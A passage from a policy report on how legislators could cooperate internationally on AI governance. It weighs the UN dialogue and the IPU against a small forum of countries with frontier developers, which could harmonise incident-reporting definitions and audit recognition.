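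The Dialogue includes both the United States and China, and a scientific panel advises it. A legislator could use the panel's findings at home even if the governments agreed on nothing. Parliaments have played only a minor part in the Dialogue so far. When governments launched it, the IPU's Secretary General appealed for legislators to take part (Chungong (2025), in *Discours de M. Martin Chungong*). Ten months later the IPU co-hosted a side event on parliamentary oversight.

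The UN's role could grow under new leadership. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of the next Secretary-General critical because António Guterres is leaving at an important time for AI governance. But a Secretary-General cannot pass laws either, and would need the same governments to agree.

**A small forum of countries with frontier developers.** The Westminster Foundation for Democracy comes closest to proposing such a forum. It wants democracies to set up dedicated mechanisms for coordinating on AI, which would leave out China. A forum based on where developers are would include legislators from the United States, China, Britain, France and the European Parliament. California and New York should also have seats, because they have more experience of legislating on frontier developers than most national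 parliaments. GLOBE tried a similar design for climate change.

Such a forum could do work that would be impractical in the IPU. Its members might write a common definition of a reportable incident, so that a company facing a 72-hour deadline in New York and a 15-day deadline in California would at least be reporting the same events. They could also agree on when one jurisdiction should accept an audit done in another. Both tasks are narrow enough for legislators and their legal staff to finish in a year, and would produce wording that researchers could look for in later laws.

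The main difficulty would be getting the American and Chinese legislators to attend and keep attending. Members of the US House of Representatives and China's National People's Congress set a modest precedent in 1999, when they established formal exchanges. A small forum would also lack the IPU's claim to speak for most of the world. Countries without developers would bear some of the risk but have no vote. They could reasonably object, and they might be less willing to adopt the forum's texts on misuse, where their laws matter as much as anyone's.
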